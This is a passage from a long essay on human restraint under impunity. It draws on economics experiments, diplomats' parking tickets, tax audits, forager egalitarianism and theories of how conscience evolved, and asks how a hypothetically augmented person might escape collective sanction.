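The 100% probably exaggerates how selfish the proposers were. The unequal splits averaged $3 against $1, so even a proposer who always took the larger share gave away a quarter of the money. In later experiments, Bolton and colleagues found that people decide how much to give over a whole session, not game by game, and by that measure the proposers with impunity were about as generous as people in dictator games. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* reports that proposers in a replication of the impunity game acted as if many responders would reject an equal split, although almost nobody did. A responder could cost the proposer money only by rejecting an equal split, so some proposers may have chosen the unequal split because it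 seemed safer.

The responders also never learned who had made them an offer. They could not confront a greedy proposer afterwards or warn their friends about him, so he risked neither punishment nor lost cooperation.

### Contributions to a common pool

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied impunity in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, but a player who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

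The 112 students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish one another. After seeing each member's contribution, a player could assign points to another, and each point cut that person's earnings for the round by a tenth. Assigning one point cost the punisher one token, and assigning ten cost 30. Purely selfish players would never pay to punish, so if everyone were selfish and knew the others were too, nobody would contribute in either version. The table shows average contributions in tokens.

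| Groups | Ten-round average, no punishment | Ten-round average, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students changed their behaviour as soon as the rules changed. In two sessions with new partners each round, punishment was possible at first, and students gave about 12 tokens. Contributions dropped in round 11, when punishment ended, and kept falling until they settled just below 2 in round 18. In a session that ran in the opposite order, contributions fell towards 2, jumped when punishment became possible, and reached 13 by round 20.

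In the rounds without punishment, players saw only the group's total, so anyone who gave nothing was better hidden as well as safer from punishment. To test whether this mattered, Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions without punishment in which players saw every contribution. People gave no more than when they saw only the total, though nobody's name was visible in either version.

Few players started out completely selfish. In 12 other experiments without punishment, average contributions began at 40–60% of what players had, but by the final round 73% of players gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people cooperate only while others do. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, so a few selfish players can lower contributions across an otherwise willing group.

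Everyone in these groups gained impunity at once, but an augmented person might be the only one who has it. Her neighbours could still punish one another, so their cooperation might survive, and she could keep benefiting from it without contributing.

### Groups that punish cooperators

Punishment does not always support good behaviour. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could spend one token to make another player lose three. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

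| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

In some cities, students often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Revenge was probably one motive, since students who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to do this. Punishment raised contributions less in cities where this was more common, and in five of the 16 cities it made no significant difference.

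Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Countries differ in many other ways, so these links may not be causal. The economist Herbert Gintis connected low levels of such punishment with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit the pattern.

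Students in Boston gave nearly twice as much as students in Muscat when they could punish one another, and slightly less when they could not. Good behaviour under sanctions is therefore poor evidence of inner restraint. A readiness to punish unfairness does not show that someone is generous, either. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) cite two studies in which the lowest offers people would accept in the ultimatum game had little relation to how kindly they behaved in other games. Some of the people who now punish others for behaving badly might behave no better than anyone else if they could not be punished themselves.

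### Diplomats' parking tickets

United Nations diplomats in New York had closer to real impunity than any player in a laboratory game. The police could ticket their illegally parked cars, and the city knew each registered owner's name and country, but until late 2002 diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make the owner pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007) report in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* that diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid between November 1997 and the end of 2002, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business, and 7% of the violations were for blocking fire hydrants.

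In October 2002 the US State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before and after the change.

| Country | November 1997 to November 2002 | November 2002 to November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
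| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Across all 149 countries, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Diplomats committed fewer violations rather than just paying more of their tickets, because the estimates that include paid tickets also imply a fall of more than 90%. The new rule did not make illegally parked cars easier to spot, so the fall is good evidence that s matters on its own. The threat of losing a special number plate was enough to produce it, though that penalty is much milder than prison.

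But sanctions cannot explain why diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left essentially no tickets unpaid while they had immunity. Fisman and Miguel credit the norms that diplomats brought from home. Allowing for the size of each mission, they estimate that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would reduce unpaid tickets by about 80%. Many countries do not fit this pattern, however. Kuwait had the worst record despite a better than average corruption score. Diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador left no tickets unpaid, even though both countries had worse than average scores. The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18.

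Diplomats' feelings about the host country may have mattered too. Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, found more violations among diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably. Countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries. Fisman and Miguel suggest goodwill as the reason, but some governments may have feared losing the money. Diplomats also answer to employers at home who can discipline or recall them, so inner restraint alone may not explain even Norway's record.

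The diplomats' behaviour changed enormously once New York could punish them, but some had behaved well even before that. This makes sense if people differ in g, because a penalty changes the behaviour only of those who would otherwise offend. It also hides who those people are. After 2002, Kuwait's diplomats had fewer unpaid tickets per head than Italy's and almost as few as Germany's, and nobody could have guessed their earlier record from this. A clean record under ordinary law would be similarly weak evidence of how someone would behave after augmentation.

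In the common-pool game, by contrast, the cities differed more when punishment was possible than when it was not. This may be because New York applied one rule to every mission, whereas students in each city punished in their own way, and some punished the people who contributed most.

### Tax audits and police cameras

Tax evasion in Denmark is a useful comparison because the chance of discovery is mainly what varies. An employer usually tells the tax authority what it pays each worker, but a plumber paid in cash may be the only person who can report that income. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority chose at random for thorough audits. According to the abstract, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer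 reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that only about 2% went untaxed overall.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes the low total evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. The two rates alone don't prove this, since self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. But when the tax authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit, they declared more of the income that only they could report, and the increase was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. Even so, taxpayers declared most of the income that was easiest to hide, just as people who could lie safely about die rolls gave up most of the possible gain.

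If people care about being discovered only because of the consequences, making wrongdoing more visible should change their behavior little when punishment is unlikely. A large trial of police body cameras in Washington, DC, is consistent with this prediction but does not prove it. Researchers randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 officers. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and on civilian complaints. The result surprised many people because a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, had suggested that cameras calm officers down, as Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* recounts.

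Washington's officers may have expected no punishment for what the cameras recorded. But they may already have been behaving well, or assumed that bystanders were filming them anyway. Decisions to use force can take a second or two, which leaves little time to think about a camera. The trial does not separate these explanations, so it is at most weak evidence about impunity.

### Temporary immunity and permanent impunity

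An augmented person might have impunity for life, whereas a diplomat has immunity for only a few years. Even temporary immunity seems to weaken restraint. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, and that the increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption. Some may have arrived unsure what they could get away with, like the students who lied more on their second visit to the Zurich laboratory. Nobody knows where the increase would have stopped, because the diplomats left or the city began to enforce the rules.

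The offences were also minor. Someone who blocks a loading zone because she can't be fined may be horrified by robbery, so the diplomats' parking record cannot show how many people would commit serious crimes if they couldn't be punished. The gains were small too, as in the die-roll experiments. A diplomat saved a few minutes or the price of a garage.

The diplomats also lived in a city where other drivers obeyed the rules, which kept the streets passable and made it worthwhile for diplomats to break those rules. They needed landlords, schools and colleagues who would deal with them, and this may have limited how badly they behaved. Someone with permanent impunity who still needed such people would have the same reason for restraint, perhaps a stronger one, since she would have to live with their opinion of her for decades. A person whose immunity is about to end may instead take what she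 can while it lasts. In this respect, permanent impunity could be safer than temporary immunity, but only if the person still depended on others.

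## Reverse dominance hierarchies: how groups restrain strong individuals

New York could not make diplomats park legally until the State Department let it take away their licence plates. Nomadic foragers, who live by hunting and gathering and move camp several times a year, traditionally had no government to turn to. Yet in most of the bands anthropologists have described, even the best hunter cannot give anyone orders. If ordinary people can restrain a stronger neighbour without police or courts, they might be able to restrain an augmented one.

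### Boehm's thesis

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, explained this equality in a 1993 article, parts of which appear in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. Chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos all have dominance hierarchies, as do human chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, but nomadic bands seem to be the exception. In 1991 Bruce Knauft had described hierarchy in human political history as a U-shaped curve that starts high with our ape ancestors, falls during a long period of equality among foragers, and rises again after farming began. It was hard to explain how a species could lose its taste for hierarchy for so long and then recover it.

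Boehm thinks humans inherited tendencies to dominate, to submit, and to resent being dominated, and never lost them. Most members of a band have little chance of coming out on top alone, so they combine against anyone who tries. Teaching notes at SIUE, a university in Illinois, summarize his thesis as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, a group whose ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

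Earlier anthropologists had mostly thought that equality arose automatically. Morton Fried, for example, argued that small groups that move constantly cannot accumulate much wealth. Boehm objected that some settled farmers and herders also live as equals, so no single way of making a living could explain the pattern. These societies all have small local groups and a belief that nobody should be bossy.

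In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) says this equality holds only among a band's "main political actors", usually the male heads of households. Men often dominate their wives, and the band does not treat that as its business. Women do take part in criticising and punishing upstarts.

Boehm's thesis resembles Glaucon's story that justice began as a bargain among the weak. But Glaucon's weak people only agree to leave one another alone. In Boehm's account, the weak keep watching the strong and will use force against them, so no man is strong enough to ignore the weak. Most members of the coalition would also like to dominate, so any of them could become its next target.

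### The ladder of sanctions

In 1981 and 1982 Boehm searched a Harvard library for accounts of followers who had used sanctions against people trying to control them, and for small societies that had tolerated strong personal rule. He used whatever evidence he found rather than a random sample, so his survey is a better guide to the methods people use than to how often they use them. Several hundred accounts of foragers contained only a few detailed descriptions of a political crisis. Boehm thinks this is because most anthropologists stay for only a year or two and mild sanctions usually stop trouble early.

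The table gives one example of each sanction, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Sanction | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Pintupi, Australia | Openly criticised a leader who made decisions on his own and seemed to think himself better than others |
| Ridicule | Hadza, Tanzania | Let a would-be chief see that his attempts to make them work for him amused them |
| Disobedience | Arapaho, North America | Let a chief keep his title but ignored him whenever he tried to assert himself |
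| Desertion | Batek, Malaysia | Moved away from men who were too belligerent |
| Temporary expulsion | Aranda, Australia | Sent away for several weeks an older man who had tried to take over other people's ritual rights |
| Killing | Yaruro, South America | Killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders |

The !Kung of the Kalahari, also known as the Ju/'hoansi, try to humble a successful hunter before he starts to dominate others. Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived with them, learned that a man who has killed a large animal is supposed to sit down in silence and wait for someone to ask what he saw. He answers that he is no good at hunting and saw perhaps one tiny thing, which tells everyone that he has killed something big. The people who go to carry in the meat then complain that he has dragged them so far for a "pile of bones". A healer told Lee that a young man who kills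 a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill somebody, so they insult his meat to "cool his heart".

Another !Kung custom separates credit for a kill from hunting skill. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal shares out the meat, and the men trade arrows so often that the owner may not have been on the hunt.

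Milder sanctions can fail against someone people fear, because whoever speaks up first may risk his life. Boehm found bands that put up with a killer or a menacing shaman until somebody killed him. A !Kung man named /Twi had already killed three people when his community ambushed him in daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows at him until he looked, in one informant's words, "like a porcupine". After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Since everyone had taken part, his relatives could not single out one person for revenge.

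The threat of expulsion is stronger the more a person needs the group. In the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death, so exile should have been a severe threat. But some men who had fled after committing murder or stealing another man's wife formed colonies of outcasts and survived by working together. In the cost model's terms, they had regained much of the cooperation (f) they had lost through their offences.

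### Norm enforcement in 308 conversations

While Boehm's survey collects dramatic episodes from many societies, Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, studied criticism and praise in the everyday conversations of one. She used notes on 152 conversations from four camps in Botswana in 1974 and 156 from two villages in Namibia in 1996–97. People criticized somebody's conduct in 171 of the 308 conversations and praised it in only 22, just one of which included praise for generosity. Wiessner suggests that people avoid thanking a generous person because thanks would imply a debt.

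The table shows what people criticised, and how often three or more of them did so together. One conversation could cover several issues.

| Issue | Times criticised | Times criticised by three or more people |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting relatives | 43 | 12 |
| Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 27 |
| Acting like a big shot | 29 | 29 |
| Making trouble | 27 | 21 |
| Withdrawing from the group | 26 | 26 |
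| Land and politics | 22 | 21 |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 21 |
| Inappropriate sexual behaviour | 20 | 17 |
| Jealousy over possessions | 15 | 8 |

Acting like a big shot, the offence closest to what worries Boehm, made up only 12% of the complaints, but nobody ever confronted it alone. People usually started with jokes or mimicry. In two cases the man carried on, and over the next few days the mockery turned into harsh criticism. One of the men left for a few weeks after others refused to share meat with him. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

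The Ju/'hoansi describe some adults as "strong", mostly skilled hunters, healers and mediators. These people drew about twice as much criticism as average adults, as Boehm's thesis predicts. But the adults whom others regarded as weak drew nearly as much as the strong, so plenty of the criticism had nothing to do with restraining powerful people. The strong usually accepted it cheerfully and kept their good reputations. Wiessner thinks the criticism may even have helped them by making them look more equal to their neighbours than they were.

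Criticism had modest visible results. In 39% of all cases the target heard the complaint and gave no sign of responding. Wiessner examined 124 cases of group punishment for harm to the punishers. In 18 of them the offender visibly reformed or promised to, and in 11 the punishers suffered some harm, such as months of tension or a broken relationship. These figures probably understate the effect of criticism, since nobody can count the boasts people held back.

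Boehm argues in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that a group needs unanimity before it punishes someone, because otherwise his supporters may step in and split the group. But Wiessner found that everyone present joined in only 43 of 128 cases of group punishment, and that some people held back deliberately so that the offender would have enough friends to stay. Boehm is probably right about dangerous offenders, since a half-hearted attack on a man like /Twi could be fatal, but he is probably wrong about minor ones, since a camp can tease a boaster without everyone's help.

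The system can also break down among ordinary people. Wiessner reports that homicide among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously between 1993 and 2003 as alcohol spread, and that offenders faced few consequences because punishing them had become too risky. She adds that these informal methods would not be enough in a larger, less mobile society.

### What a coalition needs

Members of a band often spread out to look for food, so a bully can pick on them one at a time. Language allows his victims to tell each other what he did, and gossip builds a record of how each person behaves. Captive female chimpanzees, which have no language, have joined forces to stop a dominant male. This suggests that apes can resist a bully in the moment, but they cannot agree on a rule against bullying or plan an ambush for the next day.

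Weapons matter because they make killing quick. Several male chimpanzees may need ten to twenty minutes to kill one stranger. A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill even a much bigger enemy in moments, from a distance or while the enemy sleeps. Boehm estimates that weapons could have begun to change human politics by 500,000 years ago, though he admits that wooden spears would have left no trace.

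The coalition's target must also not be too much stronger than its members. Two laws of combat, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, help to show how much stronger is too much. Let e be how effective a fighter is compared with an ordinary person, and n the number of ordinary people against her. If they can reach her only one at a time, the two sides are evenly matched when

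n = e

This is the linear law. If all of them can attack at once, the sides are evenly matched when

n² = e

Under the square law, a group's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, rather than in direct proportion to them as under the linear law. A fighter 100 times as effective as anyone else is therefore a match for 100 opponents under the linear law but only 10 under the square law. The difference arises because each extra opponent adds another attack and also keeps her busy while the others attack.

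In an even match both sides wipe each other out, so ten people would be unlikely to volunteer. Adding attackers makes the fight much safer for each of them. Under the square law, √(n² − e) of the n attackers survive, so a group of 20 would lose about three people in defeating her. Under the linear law, a group of 200 would lose 100. The safety of a larger group may explain why people who are too frightened to criticise a killer will still help a whole camp to shoot him.

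Boehm estimates that an average band has about six adult hunters. Under the square law, six hunters could match someone 36 times as effective as any one of them, which is far more than the natural difference between two men with spears. The laws are crude, though, because they assume that a fighter weakens steadily as she is hurt. If someone 100 times as effective as each of her opponents instead fought at full strength until she fell, it would take 14 people to beat her, not 10. The laws also leave out surprise, and one man may be able to defeat a sleeping enemy alone.

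Coalitions also need members who will take risks for a victim. Sergey Gavrilets's *On the Evolutionary Origins of the Egalitarian Syndrome* (2012) uses a mathematical model to show how this willingness could evolve. In the model, strong individuals take resources from weak ones and leave more offspring. This lowers the relative reproductive success of everyone else in the group, so they all benefit if someone stops the theft. Natural selection can then favour helping the victim, but only if coalitions are very effective against bullies. Helping would bring no advantage against a bully whom no coalition could beat.

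### The dispute over forager equality

Boehm follows Knauft in assuming that humans lived as equals for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies appeared. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki dispute this in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), arguing that some people of that period probably lived in large, settled and unequal communities. Recent nomadic foragers have mostly lived on land that farmers did not want, whereas earlier foragers also had rich coasts and river valleys to themselves. Boehm accepts that some settled foragers were hierarchical, such as the Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast, so the disagreement is mainly over how common such societies were.

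David Graeber and David Wengrow like Boehm's idea that foragers think deliberately about politics, but in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) they object that he assumes everyone chose the same arrangement for tens of thousands of years. They point to lavish Ice Age burials, and to peoples who accepted strict authority in one season and lived in much freer bands in another.

If these critics are right, such sanctions are less likely to have shaped the evolution of conscience. But their criticism does not cast doubt on anthropologists' observations of how living bands treat upstarts.

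Coalitions may not be the main reason for equality in those bands. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Christopher von Rueden argue in *Egalitarianism Is Not Equality* that people may end up roughly equal without aiming at equality. Someone who values her autonomy will refuse orders, ask for a share of what others have, and leave if a neighbour becomes overbearing. If everybody does the same, nobody can get far ahead.

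Wiessner's counts give each side some support. Every camp had capable people who produced far less than others, yet only five of the 32 complaints about stinginess, greed or laziness concerned low work effort. Adults also did not scold one another for staying out of group projects. This looks more like respect for autonomy than an effort to enforce equality. But complaints about big shots always came from groups, which is what we would expect if coalitions keep such people in check.

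It is also hard to test whether foragers are suppressing a desire to dominate. A band without bullies may be deterring people who want to dominate, or it may have no such people. *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (Boehm, 2000) argues that hierarchy can develop quickly once people settle down because the desire was there all along. This is suggestive, but people who settle can also store food and defend it, which might produce hierarchy even without a strong innate desire to dominate.

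The two explanations imply different protections against an augmented person. If coalitions keep people equal, her neighbours need the means to punish her. If people stay equal because they can leave, her neighbours need a place she cannot reach and a way to live there without her help.

### How one member could defeat the coalition

A coalition takes time to form, and someone who sees it forming can act first. /Twi walked into an ambush. An augmented person might have noticed who had stopped joking with her, or whose conversations ended when she came near, and worked out the plan before all the plotters had agreed to it. Without killing anyone, she could let the first plotter know that she knew, and the others might well decide to keep quiet.

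She could also make herself too valuable to punish. In one of the villages Wiessner studied, people spent months in the 1990s trying to depose an ageing leader who had become selfish and was secretly taking tea and sugar for himself. Whenever his reputation was about to reach a new low, he regained his influence by killing a large animal and sharing it out, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could remove him. An augmented person might have cures or fortunes to hand out, which are much harder to refuse than a share of meat.

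She also wouldn't have to win over everyone, just as a modern ruler doesn't need the whole population's support. Suppose she is 100 times as effective as an ordinary fighter and 12 people are ready to attack her together. Under the square law, they would win but lose about five people. If she can persuade three of them to stay home, the other nine will lose, because 9² is 81, which is less than 100. In Wiessner's records, somebody held back in two-thirds of the cases of group punishment, without any bribe.

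A moderately augmented person would probably learn to foresee or buy off a coalition long before she could beat one in a fight, because greater intelligence alone would not protect her from a poisoned arrow. But her effectiveness in a fight, e, depends on weapons and machines as well as muscles. If they made her a million times as effective as anyone else, only 1,000 people could still match her under the square law if they could all attack at once. A good strategist would try to fight them one at a time, which would raise the number needed to a million. If she could strike from beyond their reach, no number would be enough.

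## Conscience as internalised fear of collective sanction

An augmented person who could defeat any coalition of her neighbours would have no reason to fear one, but she would have inherited her mind from ancestors who had good reason to. Boehm argues that forager bands punished their worst members for so long that natural selection gave humans a conscience, the capacity to judge and restrain their own conduct by internalised rules. If he is right, some of the restraint that foragers once imposed on one another now operates inside each person, and she might keep it even after escaping everyone else's control.

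### From punishment to self-control

Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, summarises an argument he had made at length in his book *Moral Origins* (2012):

- Bands punished members who bullied, stole or cheated, with anything from criticism to death.
- Punishment left offenders with fewer descendants. A man whom the band killed young had no more children and could not help to raise those he had. Known cheats also had trouble finding spouses and hunting partners.
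- Some people could control themselves better than others. A man inclined to bully who noticed the group's anger and stopped did much better than an equally aggressive man who could not stop.
- Over many generations this kind of self-control became more common. Its psychological basis is conscience.

Boehm calls the process social selection, because other people's choices determine who leaves descendants. The punishers only wanted to get rid of a bully, and had no plan to breed gentler people. He thinks punishment also indirectly helped generosity to evolve, by holding back the selfish people who would otherwise have exploited generous ones and by producing a conscience that let people absorb the band's teaching about sharing.

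Boehm coded accounts of 50 foraging societies to find out which offences bands punished with death. Smithsonian magazine's *How Humans Became Moral Beings* explains that he left out societies unlike any that could have existed in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. These included mounted hunters, fur traders and the hierarchical peoples of North America's northwest coast. He found 45 reports of capital punishment across 24 of the 50 societies.

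| Reason for the killing | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group by malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Other tyrannical behaviour | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 |
| Endangering the group by breaking a taboo | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating when sharing meat | 2 |
| Betraying the group to outsiders | 2 |
| Other "serious" or "shocking" offences | 2 |
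| Not stated | 7 |

Boehm counts the first four rows as intimidation, and together they account for 21 of the 38 reports that give a reason. The records cover only about a century, and he predicts that records covering 10,000 years would show every such society executing bullies. But more than half of the intimidation cases involve accusations of sorcery, and some of the accused were probably just odd or unpopular. Such killings would have favoured people who stayed on good terms with their neighbours, whether or not they were honest.

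Secret wrongs rarely led to execution. The ten societies that Boehm examined more closely all punished theft in some way, but only about half punished lying or cheating. People mostly dealt with cheats by avoiding them. If punishment shaped conscience, it should have produced stronger restraint against open bullying than against well-hidden fraud, which the ring makes easy.

Boehm's definition of conscience, which he takes from the biologist Richard Alexander, is not very reassuring either. Under this definition, conscience keeps people out of trouble with the group but also inclines them to cheat a little when they are likely to gain by it.

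He thinks conscience began to evolve faster about 250,000 years ago, when people started to depend on hunting medium-sized animals. A scavenged elephant could feed everyone even if a dominant male took the best parts, but an antelope could not, so bands had to stop such males from taking too much. In the Smithsonian interview, he guesses that conscience took 25,000 to 75,000 years to evolve.

A rough calculation suggests that this is long enough. Suppose people with a simple inherited trait have 1% more surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of people with the trait to people without it then grows by 1% a generation. For the trait to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio must grow 9,801-fold, which takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. A conscience depends on many genes and would take longer. Still, punishment could have had an effect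 without bands killing many people.

### The execution hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham developed Boehm's idea into his execution hypothesis. He supposes that half a million years ago the best fighter dominated each human group, as in chimpanzees. Language then improved until weaker men could agree on a victim and plan an ambush that put them in little danger. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) dates the first signs of the change to about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations, ago. Men who could safely kill the strongest member of their group could kill anyone else, so everybody had reason to avoid offending them.

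Wrangham's evidence for the date comes mainly from bones. Domestic animals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter bodies than their wild relatives. In a long Russian experiment, foxes bred only for tameness developed many traits typical of domestic animals. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, whereas Neanderthals show no such signs. Wrangham concludes that our ancestors domesticated themselves by killing their most aggressive men. This inference is indirect, and biologists disagree about how consistently these traits accompany tameness. Skull injuries might have provided more direct evidence, but they are about equally common in Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*.

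Wrangham also lists three problems with the hypothesis:

- No mathematical model has established when weaker men would gain by killing a dominant one, who might have been useful to them in other ways.
- Nobody knows how often Pleistocene groups executed their members.
- Chimpanzees also attack members of their own group in gangs, sometimes fatally, but they have not become gentle.

Boehm had suggested that moral outrage made human groups more effective killers, but morality cannot explain the killings if it resulted from them. Better weapons do not fit the dates, because people had good spears by 400,000 years ago and the earliest known arrows are less than 70,000 years old. Wrangham thinks the difference is that people can plan a killing together, which takes language. In the attacks on male chimpanzees that Boehm had collected, the alpha male was an attacker six times and a victim three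 times, and whoever led the gang held the top rank afterwards. Wrangham acknowledges that nobody has explained why our ancestors developed better language before they became less aggressive, or why Neanderthals did not.

Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, doubt that executions deserve so much emphasis, since Boehm himself thought milder sanctions also had evolutionary effects. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that ostracism works without the threat of death. The dispute matters less for conscience than for anatomy, because a person who can restrain herself avoids both execution and ostracism.

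Executions would mainly have removed men who lashed out in anger. Wrangham calls this reactive aggression and distinguishes it from planned, or proactive, aggression, which the executioners themselves used. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) says it is unknown how the decline of reactive aggression relates to proactive aggression. So even if the hypothesis is right, the killings may have done little to restrain a patient planner like Glaucon's shepherd.

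*The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness* (Wrangham, 2021) argues that the alliance of men also makes the rules. Some rules, such as a ban on murder, help everyone, while others, such as those that keep women and young men obedient, help mainly its members. On this view, conscience is partly a sense of what powerful people will tolerate. An augmented person stronger than any alliance might decide for herself what to tolerate, and her neighbours' consciences might gradually adapt to her wishes.

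### Rival accounts of moral evolution

Killing bullies might explain why people became less violent, but it less obviously explains why they are kind. Michael Tomasello and colleagues think morality grew out of interdependence. When food became harder to get alone, people needed partners, so each person had a stake in their partners' welfare.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber put more weight on choice in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013). If people can choose whom to work with, anyone who takes too large a share loses partners to fairer competitors. A good reputation is valuable, and being fair may be the most reliable way to get one. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* adds that it makes sense to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. But other people's motives are hard to see, so honest partners may need to make sacrifices to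 prove theirs. Gauthier's argument about translucent people has the same problem, and fails when someone becomes good enough at faking.

Supporters of cultural group selection, such as Richerson and Henrich (2012) in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, emphasise competition between groups. Groups whose customs encouraged cooperation tended to defeat or outlast others, so their customs spread. People who easily learned and obeyed such customs did better within those groups, so genes for docility could spread too.

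In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland traces moral concern much further back, to the attachment that makes mammals look after their young. Humans extended this attachment to mates, friends and eventually strangers. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that human mothers needed a lot of help with their children, and that this favoured tolerant and helpful people.

Wrangham's main objection to theories based on the benefits of cooperation is that a violent man could have taken those benefits by force. He also argues that cultural group selection probably came too late to start the decline in aggression 300,000 years ago, and that societies with more war tend to have more violence among their own members. These are good objections to the rival theories as explanations of that decline, but weaker ones to the same theories as explanations of concern for others. Wrangham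 separates a morality of fairness, with its duties and guilt, from a morality of sympathy, which he believes is much older and exists partly in other animals. Boehm likewise expects that explaining morality will take several theories.

The accounts disagree more sharply about what the rules are for. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that rules largely reflect the interests of whoever can enforce them, whereas under cultural group selection they should serve the group. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the assumption, shared by several of the accounts, that people genetically inherit special mental equipment for following rules. She argues that culture supplies most of it. If she is right, an augmented child who grew up without ordinary social training might lack much of what Boehm calls conscience.

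### Shame, psychopathy and a model of internalisation

If conscience evolved to protect people from others' reactions, moral feelings should match those reactions closely. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues tested this for shame with short descriptions of acts and traits that people look down on, such as theft, infidelity and bad table manners. Some participants rated how ashamed they would feel, and others rated how badly they would think of such a person. *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022) reports that the two sets of ratings matched closely in the United States, India and Israel, and later in 15 small-scale societies. Sadness and anxiety did not follow other people's disapproval in this way. People can also feel ashamed when others exclude or even torture them, although they know they have done nothing wrong.

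This is good evidence that shame is largely a forecast of how other people will react. Landers and Sznycer think the forecast includes the chance of discovery, which would make shame weaker when an act is concealed. They also report that people with highly valued or feared traits, such as good connections, feel less shame, which fits the idea that they have less to lose from disapproval. An augmented person could have both kinds of trait to an extreme degree. But the ratings are of imagined situations, and guilt may work differently. In Tibbetts's survey, some students expected to feel shame even if nobody found out.

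The shame results do not show that the original danger was execution, since disapproval would also be harmful if it meant losing partners. East Asian participants were more prone to shame than Western ones, partly because they believed new relationships were harder to form. This points towards the loss of partners as the danger, since being able to make new friends easily would do far more to offset that loss than to protect someone from execution.

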